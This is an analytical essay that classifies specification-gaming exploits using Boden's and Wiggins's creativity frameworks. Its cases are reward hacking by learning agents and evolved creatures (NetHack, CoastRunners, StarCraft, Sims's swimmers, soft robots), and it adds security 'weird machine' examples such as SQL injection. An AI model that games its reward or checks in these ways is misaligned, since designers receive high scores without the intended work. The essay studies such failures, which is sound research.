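# Intended and implemented search spaces: how to classify the exploits that evolution and learning find

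## Background: conceptual spaces, search and exploits

Some computer programs solve problems by search. A designer specifies what form a candidate solution can take and how to score it, and the program tries candidates, then keeps and varies those that score well. Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning both work roughly like this. Such programs occasionally produce an exploit, a result that scores well in the system as built but is not what the designer wanted. Known examples date back at least to the early 1990s.

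*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent exploit in the dungeon game NetHack. Researchers trained an agent, a program that acts in an environment, to find a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts, which no earlier program had managed. When the researchers watched the recordings, they saw that it spent its time on the first level, hunting a monster called the yellow mold, which it killed and ate. Eating yellow mold makes the player's character hallucinate, and every monster on the screen then keeps changing into other monsters at random. Often one of them would briefly turn into the Oracle. The test for success checked only whether an Oracle symbol was next to the agent, so it registered a success.

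Every step of this is legal in NetHack. The agent altered no code, and a human player could eat the same mold, but nobody who set the task would accept it as a way of reaching the Oracle. Whether the agent found an odd route within the rules or broke them depends on whether one means the rules of the running program or the rules the designer had in mind. The philosopher Margaret Boden developed a vocabulary for distinguishing between moving around inside a set of rules and changing the set. She mainly wanted to explain human creativity, so using her vocabulary to classify exploits extends that work.

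### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. "New" here means new to the person who has the idea. A schoolchild who thinks of a comparison that Shakespeare already made is still creative, because the puzzle for psychology is how anyone comes to think something they had never thought before.

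Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Examples include Macbeth's image of sleep as someone knitting up a torn sleeve and the physicist's comparison of an atom to the solar system. An intelligible link between the ideas makes such a combination valuable.

The other two kinds depend on a conceptual space, Boden's term for a structured style of thought, such as a theory in chemistry, a manner of painting or a national cuisine. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, adds that generative rules define the space, much as the rules of English syntax define which sentences are grammatical. People who work in a style usually cannot state most of its rules.

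In exploratory creativity, the rules of the space stay the same and someone finds a place in it that they had not visited before. Boden compares this to a driver who turns off the motorway into a lane they did not know existed, although it was on their map all along. Spaces differ greatly in how much is left to find. Players have already made every possible move in noughts and crosses, while the number of possible moves in chess is finite but astronomically large. In a space that large, an explorer can surprise everybody, probably including whoever made the rules.

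Transformational creativity changes the space itself by altering or dropping one or more of its defining dimensions, so that ideas the old rules excluded become possible. Boden's usual example is the benzene ring. If all organic molecules are strings (open chains) of carbon atoms, it is hard to fit benzene's six carbons together so that each keeps its four bonds. In 1865 the chemist August Kekulé proposed that the two carbons at the ends of the chain bind to each other, forming a ring. On Boden's account, Kekulé replaced the constraint "string" with "ring" and so opened up the whole of aromatic chemistry, which chemists spent many years exploring.

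Rocke's *It Began with a Daydream* opens with Kekulé's famous account of a daydream in which rows of atoms twisted like snakes until one seized its own tail. Kekulé told the story in public in 1890, and Linda Hall Library's *August Kekulé* cautions that nobody knows whether it happened that way. The classification doesn't depend on whether it did, because the old rules excluded the ring, and a chemist who reached it by calculation would have changed the same rule.

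Boden writes that to call an idea creative in the strong sense "one must identify the generative principles with respect to which it is impossible" (quoted in Dartnall, 2005, *Conceptual Spaces and Creative Minds*). Calling an idea transformational therefore requires saying which rules it transforms, and the same idea can be transformational under one set of rules but not under another.

Dartnall, reviewing the second edition of Boden's book, found the notion of a conceptual space hard to define. A generative system in the strict sense builds structures out of basic elements, as a grammar builds sentences out of words. But a sculptor carving a figure out of marble doesn't assemble elements, and neither does someone drawing a face. I assume nobody has a list of the rules for drawing faces.

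This complaint applies much less to computer programs, because somebody has had to write down their elements and rules. It still applies to the designer's idea of the task, which is usually as implicit as a painter's style. Boden also concedes that there is no clear line between exploring a space and transforming it. Any change of rule, however trivial, makes some new structure possible, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental, and later writers have disputed where to draw the line. *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) made the scheme more precise by separating the rules that define what belongs to a space (R), the rules for searching it (T) and the rules for valuing what the search finds (E).

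### How the two kinds of search work

An evolutionary algorithm imitates breeding. It keeps a population of candidates, each stored as a data structure that serves as its genome. It scores every candidate with a fitness function, copies the better ones, makes random changes in the copies (sometimes mixing two parents) and repeats the process with the new generation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) gives the example of a legged robot. If fitness is the distance the robot walks before it falls, the controllers that got farthest become the parents of the next generation, whose members may get farther still. Some systems have no explicit fitness function, and their digital organisms compete for memory or processor time.

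The range of such a search depends on its representation (what a genome can encode) and on the changes the algorithm may make to a genome. Boden compares two programs that evolve pictures. Karl Sims's 1991 program could join two whole image-generating programs or nest one inside the other, and its pictures often bore no visible resemblance to their parents. The sculptor William Latham allowed only small changes, such as a new value for a numerical parameter. He got images he could not have imagined, but they were still recognizably in his style. Boden regards evolutionary programs as the best candidates, at first sight, for transformational creativity in AI, because they rewrite the rules that generate their products. The NetHack agent, by contrast, did not change the rules of the game.

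In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly receives an observation from its environment, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action for each observation. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. In the simplest case, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over one attempt, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ, where *r*ᵢ is the reward at step *i*. Dharna and colleagues describe a household robot that learns to put away a mug, with positive reward for bringing it closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

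The outcome a designer cares about often happens too rarely for the agent to learn from it. Winning NetHack means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface, which an untrained agent will practically never do by luck. Designers therefore reward intermediate steps (called shaping) or use the game's own score. In a 2021 NetHack contest, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over, making no progress towards the amulet.

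Most of these searches run in a simulator, a program that computes what happens when a candidate acts. Simulators are cheap and can run faster than real time, so a search can make far more attempts than it could with a physical robot. The representation determines which candidates can exist, the simulator determines what each of them does, and the fitness or reward function scores the result. An assumption that the designer built into none of the three has no effect on the search. Human players bring common sense and a feel for what a game is about, as Dharna and colleagues point out, whereas only the implemented rules constrain an agent.

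People who wrote all the rules of a system can still be surprised by the outcome. Lehman and colleagues explain this with a well-known result from theoretical computer science, that for many programs nobody can predict the output without running them. In Boden's terms, a designer can define a conceptual space without having seen most of it.

### Exploits, simulator bugs and scoring loopholes

The best-known general description of exploits is a DeepMind post, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face once the arm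 had let go. Instead of picking up the red block and placing it, which is difficult, the agent flipped it over so that its bottom face was on top. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily forget such conditions because a human builder would not need to be told them.

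Whether the flipped block is a failure depends on the purpose of the experiment. It is a good sign for someone testing how well a learning algorithm maximises a given reward, since the algorithm found a new way to do that, but it is useless for someone who wants stacked blocks. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as a celebrated and unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo, and say they have no objective way to tell the two sorts of solution apart. They attribute the difference to whether the specification was right, which depends on what the designer meant.

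Their definition covers two kinds of gap that are worth distinguishing. A scoring loophole is a gap between what the score rewards and what the designer values, and it can exist without any fault in the modelled world. The Lego reward had one, and so did the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent circled a lagoon and repeatedly hit the same three reappearing targets. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. The game worked as its makers had built it, and the mistake was using the score to measure racing.

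A simulator bug, by contrast, is a fault in the modelled world that permits behaviour the designer meant to be impossible. In an experiment that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders built shelters, and the seekers eventually learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent apply force to itself even when it was not standing on the ground. The score rewarded the seekers for finding the hiders, as intended, so the fault was in the simulated physics.

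Krakovna and colleagues also count simulator bugs as specification gaming, because they take a task's specification to include the training environment as well as the reward. In their example, a simulated walking robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They call the underlying problem a "failure of abstraction", meaning that the designer made false assumptions about the simulated physics, perhaps without thinking about them. On this view, the same problem can arise outside simulation. A system that manages traffic could exploit a security hole in the routing software if its designers had assumed there was none.

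### The two main collections of cases

For a long time, researchers shared such stories by word of mouth but fixed the bugs without reporting them in print. To get the stories on record, Lehman and colleagues sent a call to the mailing lists of the digital evolution community. They received 90 submissions and chose 32, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. The people who had done the experiments became co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand.

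"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" sorts its anecdotes into four groups. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers cases in which experimenters asked for something other than they thought, and corresponds closely to scoring loopholes. "Unintended debugging" covers cases in which evolution exploited unknown faults in software or hardware. The other two groups cover solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations and solutions that resemble ones found in nature, neither of which need be exploits. The paper uses what it calls the standard definition of creativity, under which a creative product is original and effective. An exploit can easily meet that definition, but the definition does not distinguish exploring a space from transforming it.

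The sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (August 2026), extends the method to the rest of machine learning. Its 26 anecdotes represent the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly recorded, mostly from the scientists involved, and ten come from interviews, papers and blog posts. The authors put out a public call and also approached people they thought had a story. They mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or coerce someone, and preferred surprises that arose during other work. Their five categories, which they describe as somewhat overlapping, are superhuman performance, exploited reward functions, exploited weaknesses in the environment, failures involving large pretrained models, and discoveries in science.

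Neither collection can show how often exploits happen. Lehman and colleagues describe theirs as a "greatest hits" selection, and the call for the later one asked for surprising behaviour, especially behaviour that might seem unsafe. The classifications are also not independent of each other, because Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both collections, and Victoria Krakovna co-wrote the second as well as the DeepMind post. But the collections do describe individual cases in detail, often in the words of the person who found the fault, and we need that kind of evidence to ask which rules a given exploit kept and which it broke.

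Dharna and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward from an under-constrained environment by asking what would need to be fixed, and they call the distinction "necessarily fuzzy". In one of their cases, researchers were training agents to control armies in small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. Rewards rose and training seemed to be going well, but the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, at which point the game's built-in AI took over and fought the battle competently. The researchers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer step in, so Dharna and colleagues classified the case as a weakness in the environment. They write that they would have classified the same behaviour as a flawed reward if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for the handover.

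## One exploit, two classifications: the formal argument

In the StarCraft case, Dharna and colleagues decided whether the reward or the environment was flawed by looking at what the researchers had repaired. With Wiggins's framework, we can compare the rules directly, whether or not anyone has repaired anything.

### The universe, the rules and aberration

Wiggins starts from a universe, *U*, that contains every possible concept, abstract or concrete, finished or half-finished. It includes an empty concept, from which a search can begin. A conceptual space is a part of *U*. Transformation only means something if *U* is larger than the space. If a composer's style already contained every possible piece of music, the composer could reach all of them by exploring, and changing the style would add nothing.

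The rule set R decides what belongs to the space. It gives each concept a number between 0 and 1, and the conceptual space *C* consists of the concepts that get at least 0.5:

*C* = {*c* in *U* : R(*c*) ≥ 0.5}

The rule set T is a search technique that produces further concepts from those found so far. Applying it repeatedly from the starting point gives the set of reachable concepts. The rule set E rates the value of concepts, again from 0 to 1 and with the same threshold.

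Boden had not separated R from T. Wiggins illustrates the difference with an expert organist who can harmonise a chorale melody in Bach's style at first sight, and a student struggling to do it for the first time. The rules of the style are the same for both, but their techniques differ, and the style may contain harmonisations the student's technique will never reach. R is roughly what people in a field agree on, whereas T belongs to the individual. E also has to be separate, because a thing can be of the right kind without being any good. *A closer look at creativity as search* (Ritchie, 2012), which restates the framework more tidily, gives the example of a text that is recognisably a story but a poor one.

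T can reach concepts outside *C* that R excludes, which Wiggins calls aberration. Let *B* be the set of reachable concepts outside *C*, and *V* the members of *B* that E rates as valuable. The aberration is perfect if *V* = *B*, productive if *V* contains some of *B* but not all of it, and pointless if *V* is empty. Wiggins deliberately chose an unflattering name to reflect the hostility that changes to an accepted style often meet in the arts.

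Aberration leaves R unchanged, so it is not yet transformation. If a chemist draws a ring of carbon atoms when the theory allows only strings, the structure is aberrant, but the space changes only when someone rewrites the theory to allow rings. Wiggins argues that aberration can trigger such a change, and that a truly transformational creator must in some sense be aware of the rules it applies.

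### Separate rules for the designer and the code

Wiggins gives each creative system a single R, but a programmed search has two plausible candidates. The designer's R allows everything the designer would accept as a proper attempt at the task, foreseen or not, and defines the intended space, *I*. The code's R allows everything the running system can represent and produce, including the results of bugs, and defines the implemented space, *M* (for machine). Using both at once extends the framework, though every definition below is still Wiggins's or Boden's.

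Let *F* be the set of everything the search can find. An exploit *x* that leaves the intended space meets three conditions:

1. *x* is in *F*.
2. *x* is not in *I*.
3. The code's E rates *x* as valuable.

*F* always lies inside *M*, since a system can find only what it can produce. The aberrant set is therefore empty when measured against the code. The exploit is a new and valued point in a space whose rules have stayed fixed, which fits Boden's definition of exploratory creativity. Against the designer's rules, however, the aberrant set is the part of *F* outside *I*, which includes *x*. The aberration is at least productive, because *x* is valuable under the code's E. Only a change in the designer's R could bring *x* into the intended space, just as only a change in the theory could admit the benzene ring, so the same exploit looks transformational from the designer's side.

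The two classifications do not contradict each other, because Boden treats impossibility as relative to a set of generative principles, and each classification uses a different set. But no program ever leaves *M*, so every result of every search is "exploratory" relative to *M*, and only the comparison with *I* distinguishes exploits from other results.

People sometimes judge programs against the implemented search space alone. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents probably can't achieve transformational creativity because they work with ready-made tools, which "of course adhere to our current conception of the domain". That assumption is weak, because a tool adheres to its designer's conception only as far as its code matches that conception, and an exploit is evidence of a mismatch.

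Condition 3 uses the code's E. The designer would usually rate the exploit as worthless, so by the designer's E the same aberration is pointless. Ritchie draws a related distinction between assessing a system in its own terms and assessing it by independent measures, such as human judgement. Each of those assessments takes acceptability and value from the same source. An exploit is peculiar because it is unacceptable by the designer's standards but good by the code's.

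### A track with a missing wall

A small example shows all of these sets in full. A designer imagines a track of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with a wall at each end. A program starts in cell 2 and takes up to four steps, each to the left or right. Its score is the number of the cell where it stops. The designer expects it to learn to walk right.

The code matches this picture except at the left wall. It blocks a step right from cell 5, but it has no check for a step left from cell 0. It stores the position as an unsigned 3-bit number, which can hold only the values 0 to 7 and wraps round at the ends, so subtracting 1 from 0 gives 7.

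Three steps right take the program to cell 5, for a score of 5. Three steps left take it through cells 1 and 0 to cell 7, for a score of 7. A fourth step left would take it to cell 6. Any competent search will settle on walking left. Wiggins starts every search from the empty concept, but Ritchie's version suits this case better because it allows any starting set and a limited number of steps.

| Set | Final cells |
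|---|---|
| Intended space *I* | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Implemented space *M* | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Reachable from cell 2 in up to four moves, *F* | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Aberrant by the code's rules, *F* without *M* | none |
| Aberrant by the designer's rules, *F* without *I* | 6, 7 |

Dividing the score by 7 gives values between 0 and 1. Cells 6 and 7 then have values of about 0.86 and 1, both above the threshold, so the aberration is perfect according to the code's E.

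That depends on how the programmer happened to store the number. With an ordinary signed number, a step left from 0 would give −1 and another would give −2. The left wall would still be missing and the program could still leave the track, but it would lose points by doing so. The search would learn to walk to the right, and quite possibly nobody would ever notice the bug.

The result also changes if a concept is a whole path instead of a final cell. The original code can produce 31 different paths of up to four moves, counting the path with no moves. Three of them go through the missing wall: 2-1-0-7, 2-1-0-7-6 and 2-1-0-7-0. The last one steps back to the right from cell 7, wraps round again and stops in cell 0 with a score of 0. Two of the three aberrant paths have value and one has none, so the aberration is now productive instead of perfect. Comparing paths also shows that the mismatch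 runs in both directions. In the designer's world, a program can bump into the left wall and stay put, but the code cannot produce the resulting path, 2-1-0-0.

### Mismatches in R and mismatches in E

The track in the code has different positions from the track the designer had in mind. The designer only considered the value of cells 0 to 5, and the code scores those cells as the designer would, by their number. The mismatch is therefore in R, as it is with simulator bugs and the box-surfing in hide-and-seek.

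A bug of this sort can lead to a high score because a scoring rule usually applies far beyond the cases its author had in mind. "Score the cell number" works as well for cell 7 as for cell 3. Wiggins points out that *U* may contain very many concepts that E would value, and that a search reaches only a small part of them because R and T restrict it. A missing wall removes one of these restrictions, and the search reaches concepts that the rule would always have rated highly.

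Now suppose we repair the left wall and change the score. The designer wants the program to travel to cell 5, so the code awards a point each time the program enters that cell. A run lasts 21 moves. A program that walks to cell 5 and waits there earns one point, but one that reaches cell 5 and then steps back and forth between cells 4 and 5 earns ten. The second program stays on the designer's track and makes only moves the designer allows. If R covers only the layout of the track and the legal moves, the designer's R and the code's R are the same, so there is no aberration and the mismatch is in E.

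A scoring loophole can be classified in two ways, depending on how the designer's space is defined. The CoastRunners boat and the mold-eating NetHack agent both did things that their games permit, so their behaviour falls outside the designer's space only if the definition of that space includes what counts as doing the task. On that broader reading, shuttling between two cells is not travelling to the end of the track, and circling a lagoon is not racing. The broader reading applies here because the intended space is the set of proper attempts.

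If the designer's R may include anything the designer cares about, it will also include the designer's E, and "outside the intended space" will just mean "unwanted". The thesis would then be trivially true of every disappointing result. Wiggins's insistence that E be independent of R suggests checking whether the behaviour could count as a failed attempt. A boat that finishes last has raced badly, and a program that gets stuck in cell 3 has made a poor attempt at the track, so both are inside the intended space with low value. The circling boat is outside it because it is not attempting the race at all. This check won't settle every case, since a designer may never have thought about the matter, but it keeps the argument from becoming circular.

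*Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a framework for creative reasoning in language models, similarly separates a task's immutable requirements from its mutable rules. It counts a change as transformational only if it alters the rules and keeps the requirements. This would separate the box-surfing seekers, who still had to find the hiders, from the boat, which abandoned the race. The change must also preserve the core difficulty of the task. That would disqualify many simulator bugs, because they often help the search by letting it skip the hard part.

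Some cases, like that of the StarCraft agents, are hard to assign to either R or E, because a designer can write the same prohibition as a rule of the world or as a penalty in the score.

### Markov decision processes

*Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) translates Wiggins's framework into Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. Applying the framework requires deciding what counts as a concept. The paper lists eleven candidates, including actions, policies and whole learning algorithms, and works out three of them: states, transitions from one state to the next, and trajectories, which are longer sequences of states and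 actions.

When states are the concepts, the conceptual space is the state space of the process, and the agent searches it by following its policy. Aberration is then impossible by definition, because a policy can only lead from one state to another. On the track, the state space is all eight cells, including cell 7. The agent cannot change the state space either, so it can never transform its conceptual space. Lahikainen and colleagues see this as a conflict with Boden, who regards such transformations as the deepest cases of creativity. They suggest using the agent's current model of the state space as the conceptual space instead. A model can be incomplete, so the agent could also reach a state that its model lacks.

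The argument with two rule sets works the same way but uses the designer's model. Lahikainen and colleagues deliberately leave the designer out because they assume that the agent itself drives exploration, aberration and transformation. The choice of model matters a great deal for exploits. Once an agent has visited cell 7 hundreds of times and has an accurate model of all eight cells, nothing on the track is aberrant by its model. The designer, who still believes in the left wall, would find every one of those visits inexplicable.

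In the other two mappings, the conceptual space contains the transitions or trajectories whose probability, given the policy and the environment, exceeds some threshold. An aberration is then an improbable transition or trajectory. Suppose an untrained agent rarely steps left from cell 0. The first jump to cell 7 is aberrant and well rewarded. Training makes the step more likely, and once its probability passes the threshold, the agent has, on these definitions, transformed its conceptual space. But the agent would also transform the space by learning to walk right to cell 5. These mappings describe learning in general and do not distinguish an exploit from what the designer wanted the agent to learn.

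*Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Gizzi, Nair and colleagues, 2022) also measures creativity against what the agent knows. In its example, a robot must leave a small room with the lights off, and the lights stay off only while something holds down a switch. The robot knows how to move and how to push a box to an empty spot. It has to discover that it can push the box onto the switch, an action outside its initial conceptual space. The designer put the switch and the box in the room, so the solution is new to the robot but does not surprise the designer. Walking left on the track, by contrast, is an ordinary move for the agent, but it leads somewhere the track's designer thought did not exist.

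*Creativity of Deep Learning* (Basalla, Schneider and vom Brocke, 2020) uses another mapping, in which a neural network's parameters are the search space and its architecture and training settings are the boundary. It lists a 2015 game-playing network under exploration and also under transformation of both the search space and the boundary. If the concepts were states instead, such a network could not transform its conceptual space. Calling a program transformational therefore means little unless we know what the concepts are and whose rules define the space.

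### Weird machines

Computer security has a well-developed version of the same comparison. Security researchers use the term "weird machine" for the unintended computer that an attacker finds in a faulty program and operates through carefully chosen inputs. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the history of the idea and singles out a 2017 paper by Thomas Dullien among attempts to formalize it.

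Dullien argues in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* that a software flaw can be defined only by comparison with a flawless version of the program. The flawless version is the intended finite-state machine, which consists of the states and moves that the developer meant the program to have. This machine usually exists only implicitly, and the real program emulates it on a general-purpose computer. Each state of the computer falls into one of three classes. A sane state represents a state of the intended machine. A transitory state is a harmless stage between one sane state and another, which always completes before the program produces any output. Every other state is weird.

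Cells 6 and 7 are weird states. The transitory class prevents false alarms. If the code handled the right wall by adding 1 and then resetting any 6 to 5, the stored number would briefly be 6 at every bump, and nobody would call that an exploit.

For Dullien, an exploit requires an attacker to reach a weird state and use it to violate a security property, a statement about the intended machine that is supposed to hold whatever anyone does. The argument about search has the same structure, with aberration in place of the weird state and the high score in place of the violated property. But an attacker picks a target and works towards it, while an evolutionary algorithm is guided only by the score.

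Dullien's worked example is a server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, and gives out a secret only to someone who sends the right password. Dullien wrote one version with a plain array and another with linked lists, and let an attacker flip a single bit of memory at a time the attacker chooses. In the linked-list version, the flipped bit shifts a pointer, so the server treats one of the attacker's own secrets as a password. When the server clears that supposed entry, it overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. For the array version, Dullien proved that flipping a bit gives the attacker no significant advantage. Both versions implement the same intended machine, so whether it can be exploited depends on the details of the implementation, as with signed and unsigned numbers on the track.

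*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) identifies a gap in this definition. A faulty program can pass directly between two sane states that the intended machine does not connect, without entering a weird state. Suppose the track's position wrapped round after 5 instead of after 7. One step left from cell 0 would then lead through a wall to cell 5, where the program would collect the highest legitimate score. Comparing cells would give an empty aberrant set. Only comparing transitions or paths would reveal the exploit, which is a good reason to compare whole behaviours where possible.

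Real software has faults like this. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) describes earlier tests of programs that implement TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The testers could get a server to skip required steps, including checking the client's identity, by sending messages in an order the programmers had not anticipated. They did not corrupt any memory, and each state of the protocol was legitimate on its own, but the designers had never intended the sequence.

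All of this assumes that the intended machine is known. Paykin and colleagues object that a model in a programmer's head is too vague to reason about, and they replace it with a program in a high-level language. An exploit is then an attack that makes the compiled program behave in a way that no surrounding high-level code could. In one example, the high-level program asks for a user's number and returns that user's record. The compiled version accepts any text, so an attacker who types "0 OR true" gets every user's record.

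The replacement makes the designer's R exact, but it can get the designer's intent wrong. Paykin and colleagues describe an attack in which an overlong password guess makes the error message run on and print the real password. The programmer would surely call this an exploit, but their definition does not, because the surrounding code could have printed the same characters anyway and the high-level language does not protect constants written into a program. Simulator designers seldom write even this much of a specification, so the evidence for their R comes mainly from what they wrote about the task and how they reacted to the result.

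## Simulated creatures that gain energy from calculation errors

In simulated physics, part of the designer's R is easy to state even if nobody wrote it down. Bodies should obey the laws of motion, so they should not gain energy without a source or start moving without pushing against something. Simulators seldom enforce these laws directly, so the laws hold only as far as the program calculates movement correctly. A search that scores creatures by speed or height will favour any creature that gains speed or height from calculation errors.

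### Sims's swimmers and jumpers

A few years after evolving pictures, Karl Sims began evolving bodies. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows creatures built from blocks, which swim, walk, jump, follow a target and compete for a green cube. Joints connected the blocks, and a small network of calculating units used input from the creature's sensors to set the forces at the joints. The genome described the body and the network together, so the search could change both. A typical population had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived each round of testing.

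Sims simulated swimming by turning off gravity and adding a drag force to every moving surface, and he scored creatures by their speed. Lehman and colleagues report that the simulator at first calculated movement with Euler's method, the simplest technique available, which worked well for ordinary motion but built up errors when something moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

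The jumpers exploited a different fault, in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. A real animal cannot launch itself like this, because when one part of its body pushes another, the second pushes back equally hard, so the forces cancel and the centre of mass gains no speed. The faulty collisions must have produced forces that did not cancel. Other creatures evolved paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them, which worked because the simulated physics did not conserve momentum properly.

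### How Euler's method adds energy

A simulator calculates positions and velocities every *h* seconds. Euler's method assumes that velocity and acceleration keep their starting values throughout each step. A body on a curved path therefore moves in a short straight line, ends up slightly off the curve, and starts the next step from there.

A weight on a spring shows what this does to energy. Let *x* be its distance from the resting point, *v* its velocity and ω its angular frequency, which is high when the spring is stiff or the weight is light. The spring accelerates the weight by −ω²*x*, so one Euler step gives:

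*x*ₙₑ𝓌 = *x* + *hv*

*v*ₙₑ𝓌 = *v* − *h*ω²*x*

For each kilogram of weight, the energy is ½(*v*² + ω²*x*²). Putting the new values into this formula gives:

½[(*v* − *h*ω²*x*)² + ω²(*x* + *hv*)²] = ½(*v*² + ω²*x*²) × (1 + ω²*h*²)

The terms that contain *xv* cancel, leaving the old energy multiplied by 1 + (ω*h*)². The energy grows by this factor at every step, wherever the weight is in its swing, although the energy of a real frictionless spring would stay constant. On a graph of *v* against ω*x*, the true motion follows a circle, and a larger circle means more energy. An Euler step moves along the tangent, so it always ends outside the circle.

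With ω*h* = 0.1, one full swing takes about 63 steps and each step adds 1% to the energy. After 100 steps, the energy is about 2.7 times its starting value. With ω*h* = 0.5, each step adds 25%, and the energy reaches about 9.3 times its starting value in 10 steps, before the weight has completed one full swing.

These errors can go unnoticed until something moves quickly. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, a weight with ω = 1, which takes about six seconds to swing back and forth, gains about 10% in energy over a 10-second trial. If the weight swings ten times as fast, its energy grows by a factor of about 21,000.

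The spring example only illustrates the mechanism. Sims's model had jointed blocks and drag, and a spring force that pushed back any joint bent past its limit. A small, light part would oscillate fastest against such a spring, which fits the twitching, but Lehman and colleagues do not say which forces the swimmers used.

Sims reportedly patched the exploits. The simulator he described in 1994 used a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which samples the forces at several points within each step and shortens the step when the estimated error is too large. He presumably fixed the swimmers' exploit by replacing Euler's method with this one. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, a close relative, loses about 0.02% of the spring's energy per step at ω*h* = 0.5, where Euler's method adds 25%. The change from gain to loss matters as well as the smaller error, because a creature gains no speed from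 an error that drains its energy.

Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that let them gain energy, even a rounding error. He thought this was a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though perhaps not a practical one. After the bugs were fixed, the search produced creatures that wagged their tails, creatures with flippers, and long water snakes.

### Classifying the swimmers and jumpers

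Both behaviours are exploratory relative to the code, as every search result is, but aberrant relative to what Sims intended. The mismatch is in R, because speed and height were reasonable things to score and the fault was in the simulated world.

Comparing single states would miss the swimmers' exploit, because at any one moment a twitching swimmer has a position and a speed that a real body could have. The fault is in the transition from one state to the next, where calculation errors add energy. The track that wrapped round from cell 0 to cell 5 had the same kind of fault.

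The boundary can also be a matter of degree. Under Euler's method even the slow weight gains some energy, so a rule against all free energy would put ordinary swimmers outside the intended space. Any designer who uses an approximate method has to tolerate small errors. Wiggins's graded R allows for such degrees, but nobody has said how much free energy should put a swimmer outside the intended space.

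In the video game NERO, players train robots and can put up walls for them to learn to walk around. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls instead, which Lehman and colleagues attribute to a little-known bug in the game engine. Walking up a vertical wall is outside the intended search space under any interpretation. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to walk around the walls.

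### Soft robots that vibrated across the floor

In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved robots made of soft cubes, usually on a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. Two of the four materials worked as muscles, swelling and shrinking by 20% in opposite rhythms, and the other two were passive, one soft and one stiff. The score was the distance the centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles. The published robots gallop, inch along like caterpillars and flap arms like wings. Several scientists tried to design faster robots by hand with the same materials and failed. These gaits belong to the intended space even though nobody foresaw them.

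An exploit turned up in the same line of work. Lehman and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. To save computing time, the simulator estimated how short its time step had to be from the number of cells in the robot. More cells meant a shorter step.
2. Robots evolved that had only a few cells, so the simulator ran them with a long step.
3. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could pass from above the ground to below it before the program registered any contact.
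4. The program then found the cells underground and applied an upward force to push them out.
5. This force gave the robot energy that neither its muscles nor gravity had supplied. The robot vibrated, and the vibration carried it quickly across the floor.

*Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* (Hiller and Lipson, 2012) describes the simulator, VoxCAD. Its floor behaves like a spring that is only as stiff as the cell touching it, because a stiffer floor would force the whole simulation to take shorter time steps. Hiller and Lipson knew that cells could therefore sink well into the floor, and they accepted this because the overall behaviour still looked right. Sinking into the floor resembles one of Dullien's harmless transitory states, and is not in itself an exploit, as long as the cell comes out with no more energy than it should have.

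VoxCAD also uses a variant of Euler's method that updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to move the cell. For a spring, the energy then fluctuates within fixed limits instead of growing as derived above, provided ω*h* is below 2. At ω*h* = 0.5, the highest energy is never more than about 1.7 times the lowest. The free energy more likely came from contact with the floor, where the spring switches on and off.

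A simulated cell that bounces off a floor can gain or lose energy depending on where it is when each time step ends. Suppose a cell of mass 1 moves down at speed 1, with a time step of 1 and no gravity or damping, and the floor pushes back with a force equal to half the cell's depth below floor level. If one step ends with the cell exactly at floor level, the next ends with it one unit deep, without having met any resistance. The floor then pushes it out over several steps, and it leaves at a speed of 1.0625, with about 13% more energy than it had before. If the first step ends with the cell half a unit above the floor, it leaves at a speed of about 0.97 and has lost about 6% of its energy. Selection would favour robots whose shape and rhythm happened to produce gains.

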